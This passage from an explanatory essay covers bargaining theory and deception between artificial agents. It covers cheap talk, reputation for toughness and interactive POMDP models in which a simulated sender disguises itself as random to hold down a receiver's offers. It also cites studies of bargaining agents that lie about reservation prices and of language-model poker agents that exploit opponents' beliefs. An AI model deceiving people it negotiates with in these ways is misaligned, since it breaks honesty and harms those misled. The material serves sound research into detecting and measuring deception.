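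Talk is more useful when the bargain covers more than a price. In another of Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's examples, a dealer has one car, either red or blue, that cost $30. Half the buyers would pay $48 for their favourite colour and $46 for the other. The rest would pay $40 for their favourite and nothing for the other. A dealer who knows nothing about the buyer charges $46. If the buyer first names a favourite colour, the dealer charges $40 when the car matches and $46 when it doesn't. The dealer's average profit rises from $8 to $9, and the buyer's average gain rises from $0.50 to $2. No buyer would do better by naming the wrong colour.

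A truthful answer can also hurt the person who gives it. In a two-good example from the same paper, the seller asks which good the buyer values more, and answering truthfully shifts $4 of average gain from the buyer to the seller. The buyer can't avoid this by staying silent, because the seller can announce how it will interpret silence.

People are more truthful in conversation than these models predict. Farrell and Rabin cite a 1995 experiment by Valley, Thompson, Gibbons and Bazerman in which bargainers who could talk achieved larger gains than the Myerson-Satterthwaite limit allows. They infer that some people tell the truth despite an incentive to lie. Yet *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* found that people kept shading their bids even when an honest bid was their best strategy whatever the other side did. The theory is better at identifying when people have an incentive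 to mislead than at predicting how often they act on it.

### A reputation for toughness

When bargaining repeats, a player can also mislead by refusing offers. David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 how a small chance that a player is stubborn lets a flexible player pass for a stubborn one. They analysed a chain store that faces one potential competitor after another, but the reasoning also applies to the iterated Ultimatum Game.

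Suppose the sender can offer only 0.1 or 0.5. With probability *q* the receiver is stubborn and always refuses 0.1. Otherwise it is flexible and cares only about its total payoff. In the last round, offering 0.1 earns the sender 0.9(1 − *q*) on average, while offering 0.5 earns 0.5 for certain. The sender therefore does better by offering 0.5 if *q* is above 4/9.

With two rounds left, a flexible receiver may refuse 0.1 to look stubborn, but the more often flexible receivers do this, the less a refusal proves. In equilibrium, when *q* is below 4/9, they refuse just often enough for a refusal to raise *q* to 4/9, so the chance that an offer of 0.1 is refused is *q* ÷ (4/9). The sender expects the same payoff from the last round whichever offer it makes now, so it compares only this round's payoffs. It offers half if the chance of a refusal is above 4/9, which is when *q* is above (4/9)², or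 about 20 per cent.

Each extra round multiplies the critical value of *q* by 4/9. With 12 rounds to go, it is about 1 in 17,000. A sender who thinks one receiver in a hundred is stubborn offers half in each of the first seven rounds, so a flexible receiver gets 0.5 instead of 0.1 in each of those rounds without refusing an offer.

Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul (2000) studied bargaining in which either side might be stubborn. Suppose the car's seller insists on 920 and the buyer on 880. Whoever gives in gains 80, and the other gains 120. Suppose also that each day of delay reduces both gains by 1 per cent. A flexible player who waits a day instead of giving in loses 0.8, but gains an extra 40 if the other gives in that day. A 2 per cent chance each day that the other side gives in is just enough to make up for the loss, and in equilibrium each side gives in at that rate.

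Each day without a concession makes both players look more stubborn. A player who starts with a 10 per cent chance of being stubborn would look certain to be stubborn after about 115 days, and one who starts at 5 per cent after about 150. But a flexible player gives in once it is certain that its opponent never will, so both must reach certainty on the same day. If the seller starts at 10 per cent and the buyer at 5, the buyer therefore gives in immediately half the time. When it doesn't, the seller's estimate of its stubbornness doubles to 10 per cent. The player who initially seems less stubborn therefore does worse, and two flexible players can waste weeks pretending to be stubborn.

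### When repeat dealing rewards honesty

Repetition can also make what a player says more reliable. In a repeated example from Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, the item costs the seller nothing and is worth either $4 or $9 to the buyer, with equal probability each round. A payoff next round is worth 90% as much as the same payoff now. Without talk, the seller always charges $9, because selling half the time at $9 earns more than selling every time at $4.

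Under a different arrangement, the buyer states its value, either $9 or $4, in every fourth round. The seller charges that amount immediately and the other amount for the next three rounds. A buyer with a value of $9 who claims $4 gains $5 now but nothing in the next three rounds, when the price is $9. If it tells the truth, it gains nothing now but expects to gain about $6.10 over the next three. The seller therefore doesn't need to detect lies. If either side visibly breaks the arrangement, the price returns to $9 permanently. The seller has only a small incentive to keep its word, since doing so earns at least $15.58 over a four-round cycle, compared with $15.48 from cheating.

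In this example the buyer's value changes every round, so a buyer who reveals it in one round gives away nothing about later rounds. In the 12-round Ultimatum Game, the receiver's minimum stays the same, so the receiver is much more tempted to hide it. A regular supplier may therefore be truthful about this month's costs and still bluff about the lowest margin it will ever accept.

A lasting reputation can also work as a commitment. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a speaker who is bound in advance to a rule for what it will report can achieve cooperation even when a conflict of interest makes cheap talk useless.

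### Withholding, bluffing and false statements of fact

A buyer who would pay up to 1,000 for a car can decline to discuss that limit, bluff by saying that 880 is their final offer, or make a false statement of fact, such as that another dealer is selling the same car for 860. A bluff misstates the speaker's own limit or intentions, which the seller can test only by refusing and waiting. The seller could check the claim about the other dealer with a phone call. Bluffs and false statements of fact are both deception because they aim to create a false belief that benefits the speaker. Silence alone is not deception, although a selection of true statements can mislead as badly as a false one.

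Without talk, the iterated Ultimatum Game has room only for bluffing, as when a flexible receiver refuses 0.1 to look stubborn.

Bluffs about a limit are so common that they may fool few experienced hagglers. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser expect a car salesperson to assume that a customer who threatens to go to a competitor is bluffing. They argue that the threat is much more believable if the customer shows the competitor's business card or, better, a written purchase proposal. False statements of fact are more dangerous for the listener, because many factual claims are true and a listener who ignored them all would lose useful information.

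Economists therefore model evidence separately from cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes one family of models in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it, and another in which they can say anything. When people can't lie, withholding information may not hide it. Suppose a car is equally likely to be worth 1,000, 900 or 800, and the seller can show a reliable inspection report. A buyer who sees no report might offer the average, 900, so a seller whose car is worth 1,000 shows the report. The buyer then expects a car without a report to be worth 850 on average, so a seller whose car is worth 900 shows the report as well. The buyer can then infer that a car without a report is worth 800.

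Evidence about the reservation prices themselves would help even more. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser cite a model by Mao, Paes Leme and Wang in which both sides can disclose verifiable information and, under the best protocol, every worthwhile trade happens. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to this model because the players can prove what they say.

Researchers need such distinctions to score an artificial bargainer's messages. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) rates an agent's honesty about its reservation price from 0 to 4. Outright lies score 0, misleading but technically true statements score 1, and withholding information scores 2. Transparency that still serves the agent's interests scores 3, and full helpfulness, even against its own interests, scores 4. On this scale, an agent that flatly misstates its limit is lying, although many human negotiators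 would call that an ordinary bluff.

### Predictions for experiments

The simplest test of shading is to change an agent's reservation price and see how far its offers move. In the uniform double auction, they should move by two-thirds of the change. Deals should fail mostly where the surplus is small, and some should fail even between competent agents. Failures between competent agents are predicted only if the ranges of possible reservation prices for buyer and seller overlap. If an experimenter always sets the buyer's reservation price above the seller's and both agents know it, a high rate of agreement doesn't show that they are honest.

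Unsupported claims about a limit should have little effect on the price, which an experimenter can check by running the same negotiation with and without messages. If a false claim does move the price, the listener is more trusting than it should be under the theory. Claims should become more truthful when the listener can check them. They should also become more truthful when the same parties expect to trade again and each deal involves new private information. If the private information is a fixed minimum, agents that expect to trade again should instead be more likely to refuse early offers that they would have accepted in a single round.

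## How does one agent deceive another in the game?

In the equilibria described so far, players know each other's strategies, even if they don't know each other's reservation prices. A seller who receives a shaded bid, for example, knows how much buyers shade. To study successful deception, we need a model in which one agent can be systematically wrong about how another chooses. Alon and colleagues use the interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) developed in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*.

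### Beliefs about another agent's beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes an agent that must act without seeing the full state of the world. The agent keeps a belief, a probability for each possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. The payoff is 10 for finding the prize, −100 for finding the tiger and −1 for listening. When the agent listens, it hears the growl from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. After one growl from the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected payoff of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent listens again. If the second growl also comes from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left rises to 97 per cent, and the expected payoff of opening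 the right-hand door rises to about 6.7.

Now suppose a second agent faces the same doors, and the tiger may change places whenever either agent opens one. The first agent can learn nothing from an earlier growl if the other has opened a door since. In an ordinary POMDP, the agent can only treat those openings as noise. In an interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), it works out when the other is likely to open a door, which depends on what the other has heard and now believes. The uncertain state therefore includes a model of the other agent as well as the tiger's position.

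That model can be a fixed rule without beliefs, such as choosing every action with equal probability. It can also be a type, meaning the other agent's aims, abilities and beliefs, and the assumption that it acts rationally on them. Those beliefs may be about the first agent's type, which also contains beliefs, so types can nest inside one another.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that an agent cannot see or directly change another agent's beliefs, and can influence them only through actions the other agent observes. In the Ultimatum Game, a sender who wants to mislead the receiver must therefore do it with an offer, and must give the receiver the offered amount if the receiver accepts.

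### Depth of mentalising

An agent's depth of mentalising (DoM) is the level at which its nested models of the other player stop. A DoM −1 agent has no model of the other player and reacts to what happened last. A DoM 0 agent assumes that the other player is at DoM −1. It can infer what the other player wants, but not what the other player thinks of it, because it assumes the other player doesn't think about it. A DoM 1 agent assumes that the other player is at DoM 0, so it can track what the other player currently believes about it and predict how its own actions will change that belief. In Alon and colleagues' simulations, senders have odd levels and receivers have even ones.

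People also seem to reason in only a few steps. *Mindgames* (Dayan, 2023) describes a contest in which about 1,500 *Financial Times* readers each chose a number up to 100, and the winner was whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average. Someone who expects an average of 50 should choose 33, and someone who expects everyone else to choose 33 should choose 22. The entries clustered at both numbers. The average was about 19, so the winning number was 13, and readers who had reasoned down to 0 lost.

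An agent can't correctly model one deeper than itself. Suppose a DoM 0 receiver tried to add a DoM 1 sender to its list of possible opponents. That sender chooses its offers by simulating the receiver, so the receiver would have to simulate itself simulating the sender, and so on without end. It could simulate a simpler version of itself, but then it would be a DoM 2 receiver, and it still couldn't model a DoM 3 sender. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this to the halting problem, where self-reference also makes a general solution impossible. The shallower agent may still notice that something is wrong, and the Aleph mechanism, a later addition to the model, relies on this.

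Computation also grows exponentially with depth. If an agent considers *M* models at each level, solving a problem nested *l* levels deep requires solving on the order of *M*ˡ ordinary POMDPs.

### How a receiver pushes up a simple sender's offers

The simulations come from the study of paranoia by Alon and colleagues and from *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024). Both papers use the 12-round game and the three senders described earlier, one random and two with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5. All three senders are at DoM −1, and the threshold senders will offer at most 0.9 and 0.5, respectively.

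A threshold sender keeps a lower bound *L* and an upper bound *U* on its next offer, starting at 0 and 1. Let *o* be its last offer, and let *r* be 1 if the receiver accepted it and 0 if the receiver refused. The new bounds are

*L*′ = *rL* + (1 − *r*)*o* and *U*′ = (1 − *r*)*U* + *ro*.

A refusal raises *L* to the refused offer, and an acceptance lowers *U* to the accepted offer. The other bound stays the same. The sender then prefers the lowest offer left in the range. Refused amounts must drop out of the range, because offers rise after a refusal according to the paranoia study, although the equations taken literally would let the sender repeat an offer just refused.

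Suppose the sender opens at 0 and the receiver keeps refusing. The offers rise by 0.1 each round and reach 0.5 in round 6. If the receiver accepts 0.5, the bounds are 0.4 and 0.5, the offer stays at 0.5, and the receiver earns 3.5 over the last seven rounds.

The receiver could hold out for more, but it can't tell the two threshold senders apart until it refuses 0.5. If it does refuse, a sender with a threshold of 0.1 will offer 0.6 in the remaining six rounds, for a total of 3.6, while one with a threshold of 0.5 will keep offering 0.5, for a total of 3. If the two are equally likely, refusing is worth 3.3 on average and accepting is worth 3.5, so the receiver accepts. This matches the simulation, in which a receiver with a threshold of zero settles for 0.5.

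The study also includes receivers with a threshold of 0.35, who count only what they get above that amount. For them, accepting 0.5 is worth 7 × 0.15 = 1.05, while refusing once more is worth 1.2 on average. These receivers do demand more in the simulation.

The DoM 0 receiver exploits the sender's rule here, but it doesn't deceive the sender, because the sender has no beliefs about the receiver that could be wrong. The receiver couldn't plan a deception anyway, because its model of the sender contains no beliefs to manipulate. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), a study of vision-language models, similarly uses an experimental design that treats deception as available only to an agent that represents what the other believes.

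### The random-sender disguise

A DoM 1 sender can simulate the receiver's reasoning and predict that the receiver will keep refusing offers if it thinks the sender is a threshold sender, but accept them if it thinks the sender is random. Dayan explains that the sender therefore gains by looking random.

One agent deceives another with its opening offer. The simulated agents choose actions by a softmax rule, so the probability of choosing an action worth *Q* is proportional to exp(*Q*/*T*). The temperature *T* controls how often an agent picks an action other than its best one. An offer of *a* is worth 1 − *a* minus the threshold to a threshold sender. The threshold lowers the value of every offer equally, so it cancels out, and both threshold types choose an opening offer of *a* with probability proportional to exp(−*a*/*T*).

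At a temperature of 0.1, they open with 0 about 63 per cent of the time and with 0.4 only about 1.2 per cent of the time. A random sender opens with each of the eleven possible offers 9.1 per cent of the time. The receiver starts by giving each type a probability of 1/3, so after an opening offer of 0.4 its belief that the sender is random is

0.091 ÷ (0.091 + 0.012 + 0.012) ≈ 0.80.

*Mitigating Deception* uses a temperature of 0.1, and the paranoia study mainly uses 0.01. The same calculation gives very different results at the two temperatures:

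| Opening offer | Belief in "random" at *T* = 0.1 | Belief in "random" at *T* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 91% | over 99.9% |

At 0.01, a threshold sender almost always opens with 0, so even an opening offer of 0.1 looks random. In the paranoia study, the disguised sender opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, then keeps making the lowest offer it can.

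Both papers explain that the receiver can't detect this drop because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers. The receiver's belief also depends on how likely a threshold sender is to produce the sequence. Suppose that at a temperature of 0.1 the sender opens with 0.4, the receiver accepts, and the sender then offers 0.1 twice. Threshold senders offer 0.1 more often than random ones do, so the receiver's belief that the sender is random falls from 80 per cent to 60 and then 34. If the sender offers 0.2 instead, the two kinds of sender are about equally likely to have made the offer, and the belief stays near 80 per cent for the rest of the game.

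A receiver that is 80 per cent sure the sender would not respond to a refusal still sees a one-in-five chance that it would. Refusing 0.2 in round 2 gives up 0.2, but a one-in-five chance of raising each of the ten remaining offers by 0.1 is also worth 0.2 on average. At this temperature, the disguise is only just good enough to support offers of 0.2, while at a temperature of 0.01 it can support offers of 0.1 in every round.

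If the receiver accepts 0.4 once and 0.2 eleven times, it earns 2.6 and the sender earns 9.4. Without the disguise, each would have earned 3.5. The sender gains 5.9 while the receiver loses only 0.9, because the disguise prevents five refusals that would have wasted a unit each. The deception raises the players' total from 7 to 12, so a researcher who judged the outcome by the total alone would count it as an improvement.

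In Alon and colleagues' simulations in *Mitigating Deception*, the disguised sender kept 40 per cent more than the receiver expected when the threshold was 0.1, and 70 per cent more when it was 0.5. A random sender keeps 0.5 a round on average. If the percentages are relative to that figure, the disguised sender kept an average of 0.7 a round at the lower threshold and 0.85 at the higher one, and so offered 0.3 and 0.15. In a ten-round version that Dayan describes, the disguised sender earned about three times as much as the receiver.

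### A formal definition of deception

Alon and colleagues define a deceptive policy as one that knowingly gives the victim a false belief, and they require three things of it:

- **Motive.** By the deceiver's own estimate, the policy earns at least as much as any other. If *V* is the expected total reward, *V*(deceptive policy) ≥ *V*(any other policy).
- **False belief.** In some set of rounds, the victim thinks a wrong type at least as likely as the true one. If *h* is the history of play, *P*(wrong type | *h*) ≥ *P*(true type | *h*).
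- **Loss to the victim.** The victim earns less than it would have if it had seen through the deception.

The victim's loss is measured as regret, the difference between what its choice earns and what an agent one level deeper than the deceiver would have earned. For a DoM 0 receiver facing a DoM 1 sender, the comparison is with a DoM 2 receiver. The victim can't know what that receiver would have earned, so the loss is estimated as the reward the victim got minus the reward it expected.

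The disguised sender meets all three conditions. It gives up 0.3 by opening with 0.4 instead of 0.1, but it recovers this within a few rounds because the receiver's false belief stops the refusals. The receiver earned 2.6, more than if it had never played, but this still counts as a loss because it would have earned more if it had known who it was playing.

The false-belief condition is weak by itself. A receiver who starts out thinking three sender types are equally likely meets it before anyone makes an offer, because a wrong type is as likely as the true one. Strictly, a DoM 0 receiver also assigns zero probability to every DoM 1 sender, so it would have a false belief about even an honest one. Alon and colleagues avoid this in practice by ignoring the sender's depth and checking only whether the receiver thinks "random" is more likely than the two thresholds.

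The estimate of the loss can also mislead, because a receiver that gets several low offers from a truly random sender earns less than it expected without being deceived. To tell deception from chance, an observer needs to know why the sender made its offers. Researchers can easily find this out in a simulation by inspecting the sender's calculations, but it is much harder to learn about a seller when only its prices are visible.

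### The same move in a price negotiation

Suppose a wholesaler sells a shop one delivery a month. Each delivery costs the wholesaler 800 and is worth 1,000 to the shop. The wholesaler charges 920 in the first month, which is an offer of 0.4, and 960 in every later month, which is an offer of 0.2. It wants the shop to think that a formula or a fluctuating market sets the price and that the shop's reaction can't change it. If the shop believes this, it stops pushing for lower prices, although the wholesaler would have lowered the price to keep the business.

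The shop mistakenly thinks that refusing is useless, though it may be right about the wholesaler's reservation price. The disguise therefore differs from the usual haggling bluff, where a seller who would accept 800 insists that 900 is the lowest possible price.

A shop that really charges everyone a fixed price isn't using the disguise, because its customers correctly believe they can't change the price. A supplier that advertises an introductory discount isn't using it either, because the customer knows the price will rise. The disguise also requires repeated deals, because a seller who makes only one sale has no later chance to profit from the false belief.

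In the game, the sender has to make a more generous opening offer to disguise itself, but a seller who can talk could simply claim that head office sets the prices.

The disguise takes away the buyer's reason to bargain for anything better than its minimum, but that minimum still limits the damage. A simulated receiver with a threshold of 0.35 refuses 0.3 even when it is certain that the sender is random, so the deceiver has to offer at least 0.4. A shop that would rather go without a delivery than gain less than 70 on it won't pay more than 930, whatever it believes about where the price comes from.

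### How much depends on the random sender

The disguise works only if the receiver thinks a random sender is possible. If the receiver assigns that possibility a prior probability of zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the sender offers. The receiver will then treat an opening of 0.4 as an unusual choice by a threshold sender and keep refusing low offers.

When the receiver starts with a small prior that the sender is random, the result depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, an opening offer of 0.4 is about eight times as likely from a random sender as from either threshold sender. That offer raises a 10 per cent belief in "random" to 47 per cent, but a 1 per cent belief to only 7 per cent. At a temperature of 0.01, an opening offer of 0.2 raises a prior of one in a million to 98 per cent. A receiver is therefore easier to fool when it has a precise expectation of how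 threshold senders behave, because any departure from that expectation looks like proof that the sender is random.

Alon and colleagues also ran the paranoia study's simulations with more noise, at a temperature of 1, where the receiver could barely identify even simple senders. The disguise still fooled the receiver but left it less certain. At that temperature, a threshold sender is almost as likely as a random one to open with 0.4, so that opening alone hardly changes the receiver's belief.

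Removing random senders from the prior wouldn't end deception. Suppose the receiver has a threshold of 0.35 and considers only the two threshold senders. If the sender's threshold is 0.1, the receiver will refuse the first eight offers to push the offer up to 0.8, and the sender will earn 0.8 over the whole game. But a DoM 1 sender with the same threshold can use the ordinary bluff about a final price. It stops at 0.5 and repeats that offer after a refusal, as a sender with a threshold of 0.5 would. The receiver concludes that 0.5 is the limit and accepts it from round 7, so the sender earns 3.

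*Mitigating Deception* also reports deception in a zero-sum game with no random type. One of two payoff tables applies, and only the row player may know which. The column player tries to infer the table from the row player's moves, and neither player sees any payoffs until the end. A DoM 1 row player begins with a move typical of the other table, and the column player then chooses the column where it loses 4 points. The two players' rewards differ by an average of 7 points.

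In both games the deceiver has a complete and correct model of how its victim thinks. The receiver's starting beliefs are common knowledge and every move is public, so the sender can calculate exactly what the receiver believes after each offer. Dayan mentions a "very critical dependence" on how the simplest senders behave, since every deeper level builds on them. Alon, in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, lists having the correct model of the other agent as one of two major problems this research has uncovered. A real seller would have to guess what a buyer believes, and might waste a generous opening price on someone who would keep haggling anyway.

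Some newer systems learn such models instead of starting with them. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) trains agents to influence what their opponents believe. The method can improve play in controlled mixed-motive games, but its results in richer games with hidden roles are sensitive to training details. In *Readable Minds* (2026), language-model poker agents that could remember earlier hands often began to reason about what their opponents thought of them, in many cases by hands 14 to 20. One wrote, "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through". A DoM 1 sender likewise considers what the other player believes about it and chooses a move that exploits that belief.

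People may be harder to convince that they have no influence. In the experiment by Na and colleagues, participants overestimated their control over random offers and refused many of them. Someone who keeps refusing would often discover that refusing changes a disguised sender's offers, unless the sender is willing to ignore the refusals and lose the money.

A receiver loses something by refusing offers from a sender that really is random, but the loss can be small. Refusing everything below 0.5 would lose it about 0.09 a round, or 1.1 of the 6 it could expect over the game. A receiver fooled into accepting 0.1 in all 12 rounds earns 1.2 instead of the 3.5 it could have earned from an undisguised threshold sender, a loss of 2.3. If those were the only two possibilities, refusing low offers would be better whenever more than about a third of the senders that looked random were disguised and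 would concede like a threshold sender.

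## When does suspicion protect a bargainer, and when does it cost?

A house buyer who loves a property may act bored during the viewing, but an experienced seller may ignore the act and keep to the asking price. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) simulate a simpler version of this as a game about fruit, in which the buyer fakes an interest and a more sophisticated seller stops believing it.

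### Feigning interest in the wrong fruit

The buyer starts between an apple and an orange, walks to one of them and eats it. Each step lowers the buyer's reward by 1. The seller watches and then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer must buy one. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. The seller knows the distances but not the values. They play only once, so neither can build a reputation.

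Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. A DoM −1 buyer doesn't model the seller, so it walks to the orange and gains 0.5. A DoM 0 seller infers that the orange is worth at least 9 to this buyer and charges 9, so the buyer gains another 0.5, for a total of 1.

A DoM 1 buyer foresees this and walks to the apple, losing 0.5. The seller now believes only that the apple is worth more than 1 to the buyer, so its best response is to charge about 5 for each fruit. The buyer then gets its orange for 5 and gains 4.5, for a net gain of 4.

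If the apple is *d* steps away, a buyer who feints loses at most 2*d* on the first fruit but lowers the price of the orange from 10 − *d* to about 5. Every buyer who prefers the orange gains by feinting when 2*d* is less than 5 − *d*, which means when *d* is below about 1.7. The simulated buyers, whose choices are slightly noisy, take the apple whatever their tastes when it is up to about 2 steps away. At longer distances, their choices depend on their tastes but still mislead the seller. When the apple is 7 steps away, they pick it only if it is worth at least about 7.5 to them, so the seller underestimates how much they like apples.

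A DoM 2 seller knows that a DoM 1 buyer takes a nearby apple regardless of its tastes, so the seller learns nothing from that choice and prices the two fruits equally. But if the buyer walks past a nearby orange to reach a distant apple, the seller treats this as very strong evidence that the buyer likes apples, because a buyer who was feinting would have taken the orange.

Ignoring a buyer's feint barely raises the seller's income in the example with the nearby apple. If all values are equally likely and the buyers make no mistakes, a seller earns 5.41 on average against naive buyers. Against feinting buyers, it earns 4.99 if it believes the feint and 5 if it ignores it. The sceptical seller avoids acting on false information, but it still lacks the information a naive buyer would have revealed.

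A DoM 3 buyer knows that the seller will ignore the feint, but it still chooses an apple it doesn't want. If it walked to the orange, the seller would take this as proof of a strong preference and raise the price to 9, which would cut the buyer's total from 4 back to 1. In the simulations, DoM 3 buyers found only minor new tricks, mostly when the fruits were about equally far away. Alon and colleagues suggest that the benefits of deeper modelling level off, at least in games like this one.

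Some earlier researchers explicitly rewarded artificial agents for hiding their intentions. These buyers and sellers only maximise their own payoffs, and the deception and scepticism follow from that. Theory of mind alone produces neither, since a buyer whose interests matched the seller's would have no reason to mislead it.

### Measuring deception and scepticism

The fruit study measures how much a buyer's first choice reveals by computing the mutual information between that choice and the buyer's preferences. With the apple 1 step away, one naive buyer in ten goes to the orange, and the choice carries about 0.47 bits of information. The choice would carry none if every buyer took the apple.

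Scepticism shows in how little the seller's belief changes. The study measures the change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the belief *p*(*r*) before the choice and the belief *p*(*r* | choice) after it:

*D* = ∫ *p*(*r* | choice) log₂[*p*(*r* | choice) ÷ *p*(*r*)] d*r*.

When a trusting seller sees the buyer walk 9 steps to the orange, it narrows its estimate of the orange's value from between 0 and 10 to between 9 and 10, a divergence of log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. If the buyer takes the nearby apple instead, the trusting seller's belief changes by only 0.15 bits and the sceptical seller's doesn't change. Even a trusting seller learns little from a choice that nearly every buyer would make, so a small change doesn't prove that a seller is sceptical. We can only tell by comparing the seller with a trusting one that sees the same choice.

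The same formula can compare how the buyer behaves with how the seller expects it to behave. If the seller expects a buyer with certain tastes to take the apple one time in ten, but that buyer always takes it, the divergence is again 3.3 bits. The divergence here measures how badly the buyer has misled the seller, which is different from how much the buyer hides. The DoM 3 buyer's choices reveal little, but the DoM 2 seller expects roughly those choices, so they hardly mislead it.

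### A receiver that expects a disguise

In the iterated Ultimatum Game, suspicion can be worth much more. The paranoia study by Alon and colleagues includes a DoM 2 receiver, which accounts for the fact that a DoM 1 sender may imitate a random one to stop it refusing low offers, and that this sender tries to infer its threshold from its answers. A DoM 2 receiver with a threshold of zero therefore refuses low offers as if its threshold were 0.35. The sender is deceived and improves its offers, though it never has to go above 0.4.

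If a sender would otherwise offer 0.1 in all 12 rounds but raises its offer to 0.4 after two refusals, the receiver gets 4 in total over the remaining ten rounds, compared with 1.2 from accepting every offer of 0.1. In the simulations, the pose worked mainly on senders with a threshold of 0.5. It had little effect on senders with a threshold of 0.1 because they were already making better offers.

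The receiver protects itself partly by deceiving the sender. By seeing through the sender's disguise, it learns that refusals can work, but it gets 0.4 because the sender has a false belief about the receiver's threshold. The sender still keeps at least 0.6 of each sum they split, so the receiver only reduces the sender's advantage.

### Over-mentalising

Over-mentalising means reading strategy into behaviour that is simpler than the observer assumes. The paranoia study gives the example of a friend who doesn't wave back when you wave to them in the street. They may not have seen you, but you could conclude that they ignored you on purpose, or even that they followed you there to upset you. A DoM 2 agent is prone to over-mentalising because it assumes that any opponent with a strategy is at DoM 1.

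When the sender really is random, the DoM 2 receiver takes about 5 rounds to recognise this, compared with 2 for a DoM 0 receiver. The DoM 2 receiver is slower because it has to rule out disguised senders, which often open with 0.3. The DoM 0 receiver only has to rule out threshold senders, which almost never open with that offer. Even if the DoM 2 receiver refused every offer below 0.5 while it was unsure, it would lose only about 0.27 over the three extra rounds, out of the 6 it could expect over the game.

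A simple threshold sender causes much greater losses. It opens with an offer of 0, which a disguised sender would almost never do. The receiver considers only disguised and random senders, so it concludes that this one is random and accepts most of its offers, which keeps them low.

If the DoM 2 receiver refuses 0 in round 1 and then accepts 0.1 in every later round, it earns 1.1. A DoM 0 receiver would have kept refusing until the offer reached 0.5 and earned 3.5. The DoM 2 receiver never learns this, because it would have to refuse an offer to see that refusals affect the next one. If it had refused in round 2, it would have given up 0.1 and been offered 0.2 in round 3. Two more refusals would have made the pattern hard to miss.

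Oddly, this paranoia makes the receiver too compliant. It accepts the same poor offers as a DoM 0 receiver facing a disguised sender, although here nobody is trying to trick it. To predict a DoM 1 sender, it simulates a DoM 0 receiver that models threshold senders, so its model already contains an accurate description of its opponent. But the simulation's rules don't let it consider that the actual sender might be that simple.

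Whether a DoM 2 receiver earns more than a DoM 0 receiver depends on which senders it meets. Suppose a fraction *f* of senders are disguised and the rest are simple threshold senders. Using the totals above, the DoM 2 receiver earns 4*f* + 1.1(1 − *f*) on average, while the DoM 0 receiver earns 1.2*f* + 3.5(1 − *f*). The DoM 2 receiver earns more only if *f* is above about 46 per cent. The exact figure depends on how quickly the disguised sender gives way, but a receiver that can't adjust its depth needs to meet a lot of deceivers before suspicion raises its average earnings.

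In the noisier simulations by Alon and colleagues, at a temperature of 1, the DoM 2 receiver still misidentified the random sender, but more charitably, as a DoM 1 agent with a threshold of 0.1 that was making mistakes. The offers were too high to come from one with a threshold of 0.5. At the low temperature, agents hardly ever make mistakes, so the receiver treats erratic offers as a deliberate strategy. The false belief in a plot therefore requires both erratic behaviour and an observer who thinks the behaviour is intentional. An agent that underestimates how often real sellers misprice things could easily make this error.

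The study proposes this as a possible mechanism for paranoia in people, but it reports only simulations. It predicts that people prone to paranoia will model simple partners too deeply, yet do as well as anyone else against partners who really are deceptive. It also suggests that an artificial agent could spread its belief over several depths instead of assuming one, which takes more computation, or reduce its own depth after learning that its partner isn't trying to deceive it.

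### Does deeper modelling pay in other negotiations?

The agents in *Negotiating with other minds* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) can adjust in this way. They play Colored Trails, a board game in which two players each have four coloured chips and a secret goal. A player moves onto a tile by handing in a chip of the same colour. Players earn 100 points for each step towards their goal, 500 for reaching it and 50 for each unused chip. Before moving, they take turns proposing trades, and each loses 1 point per round. A chip can be worth much more to one player than to the other, so a trade can benefit both.

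A zero-order agent in this study learns which offers its partner tends to accept, but doesn't consider why. A first-order agent infers its partner's goal from the partner's offers. A second-order agent also considers what its own offers reveal, so it can choose to inform or mislead its partner. This makes the second-order agent roughly equivalent to a DoM 1 agent in the Ultimatum Game.

First-order agents did worse than zero-order agents when the two negotiated with each other. The zero-order agent did best when it never changed its offers, because the first-order agent could see that the talks would otherwise fail and conceded. Understanding the other side can therefore be a disadvantage against a bargainer who won't change its offers. But when two zero-order agents refused to adapt, they reached no agreement and were penalized for the wasted rounds.

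Second-order agents typically outscored first-order ones, and two second-order agents shared the gains fairly evenly. Against a zero-order agent, a second-order agent did as well as a first-order one. The extra order probably did no harm because these agents track how well each order predicts their partner's offers and fall back to a lower order when the higher one predicts badly, which the DoM 2 receiver can't do.

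The best pairs of zero-order agents gained over 400 points between them, more than any pair of second-order agents, so deeper reasoning didn't directly increase the players' combined score. However, each zero-order agent could do better for itself by adapting more slowly, and if both did so, the negotiation broke down. When two second-order agents played, the speed of adapting that was best for each was also best for the pair.

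In the same study, 27 students also played 24 games against these agents, eight against each order, without knowing that their partners differed. The students scored 60 points more than the zero-order agents, 50 fewer than the first-order agents, and about the same as the second-order agents. When their partner used second-order reasoning, the students' offers also looked more like it, usually within a few games. People may therefore be better than the DoM 2 receiver at matching their depth of reasoning to their opponent's, although the only evidence of the students' reasoning was the offers they made.

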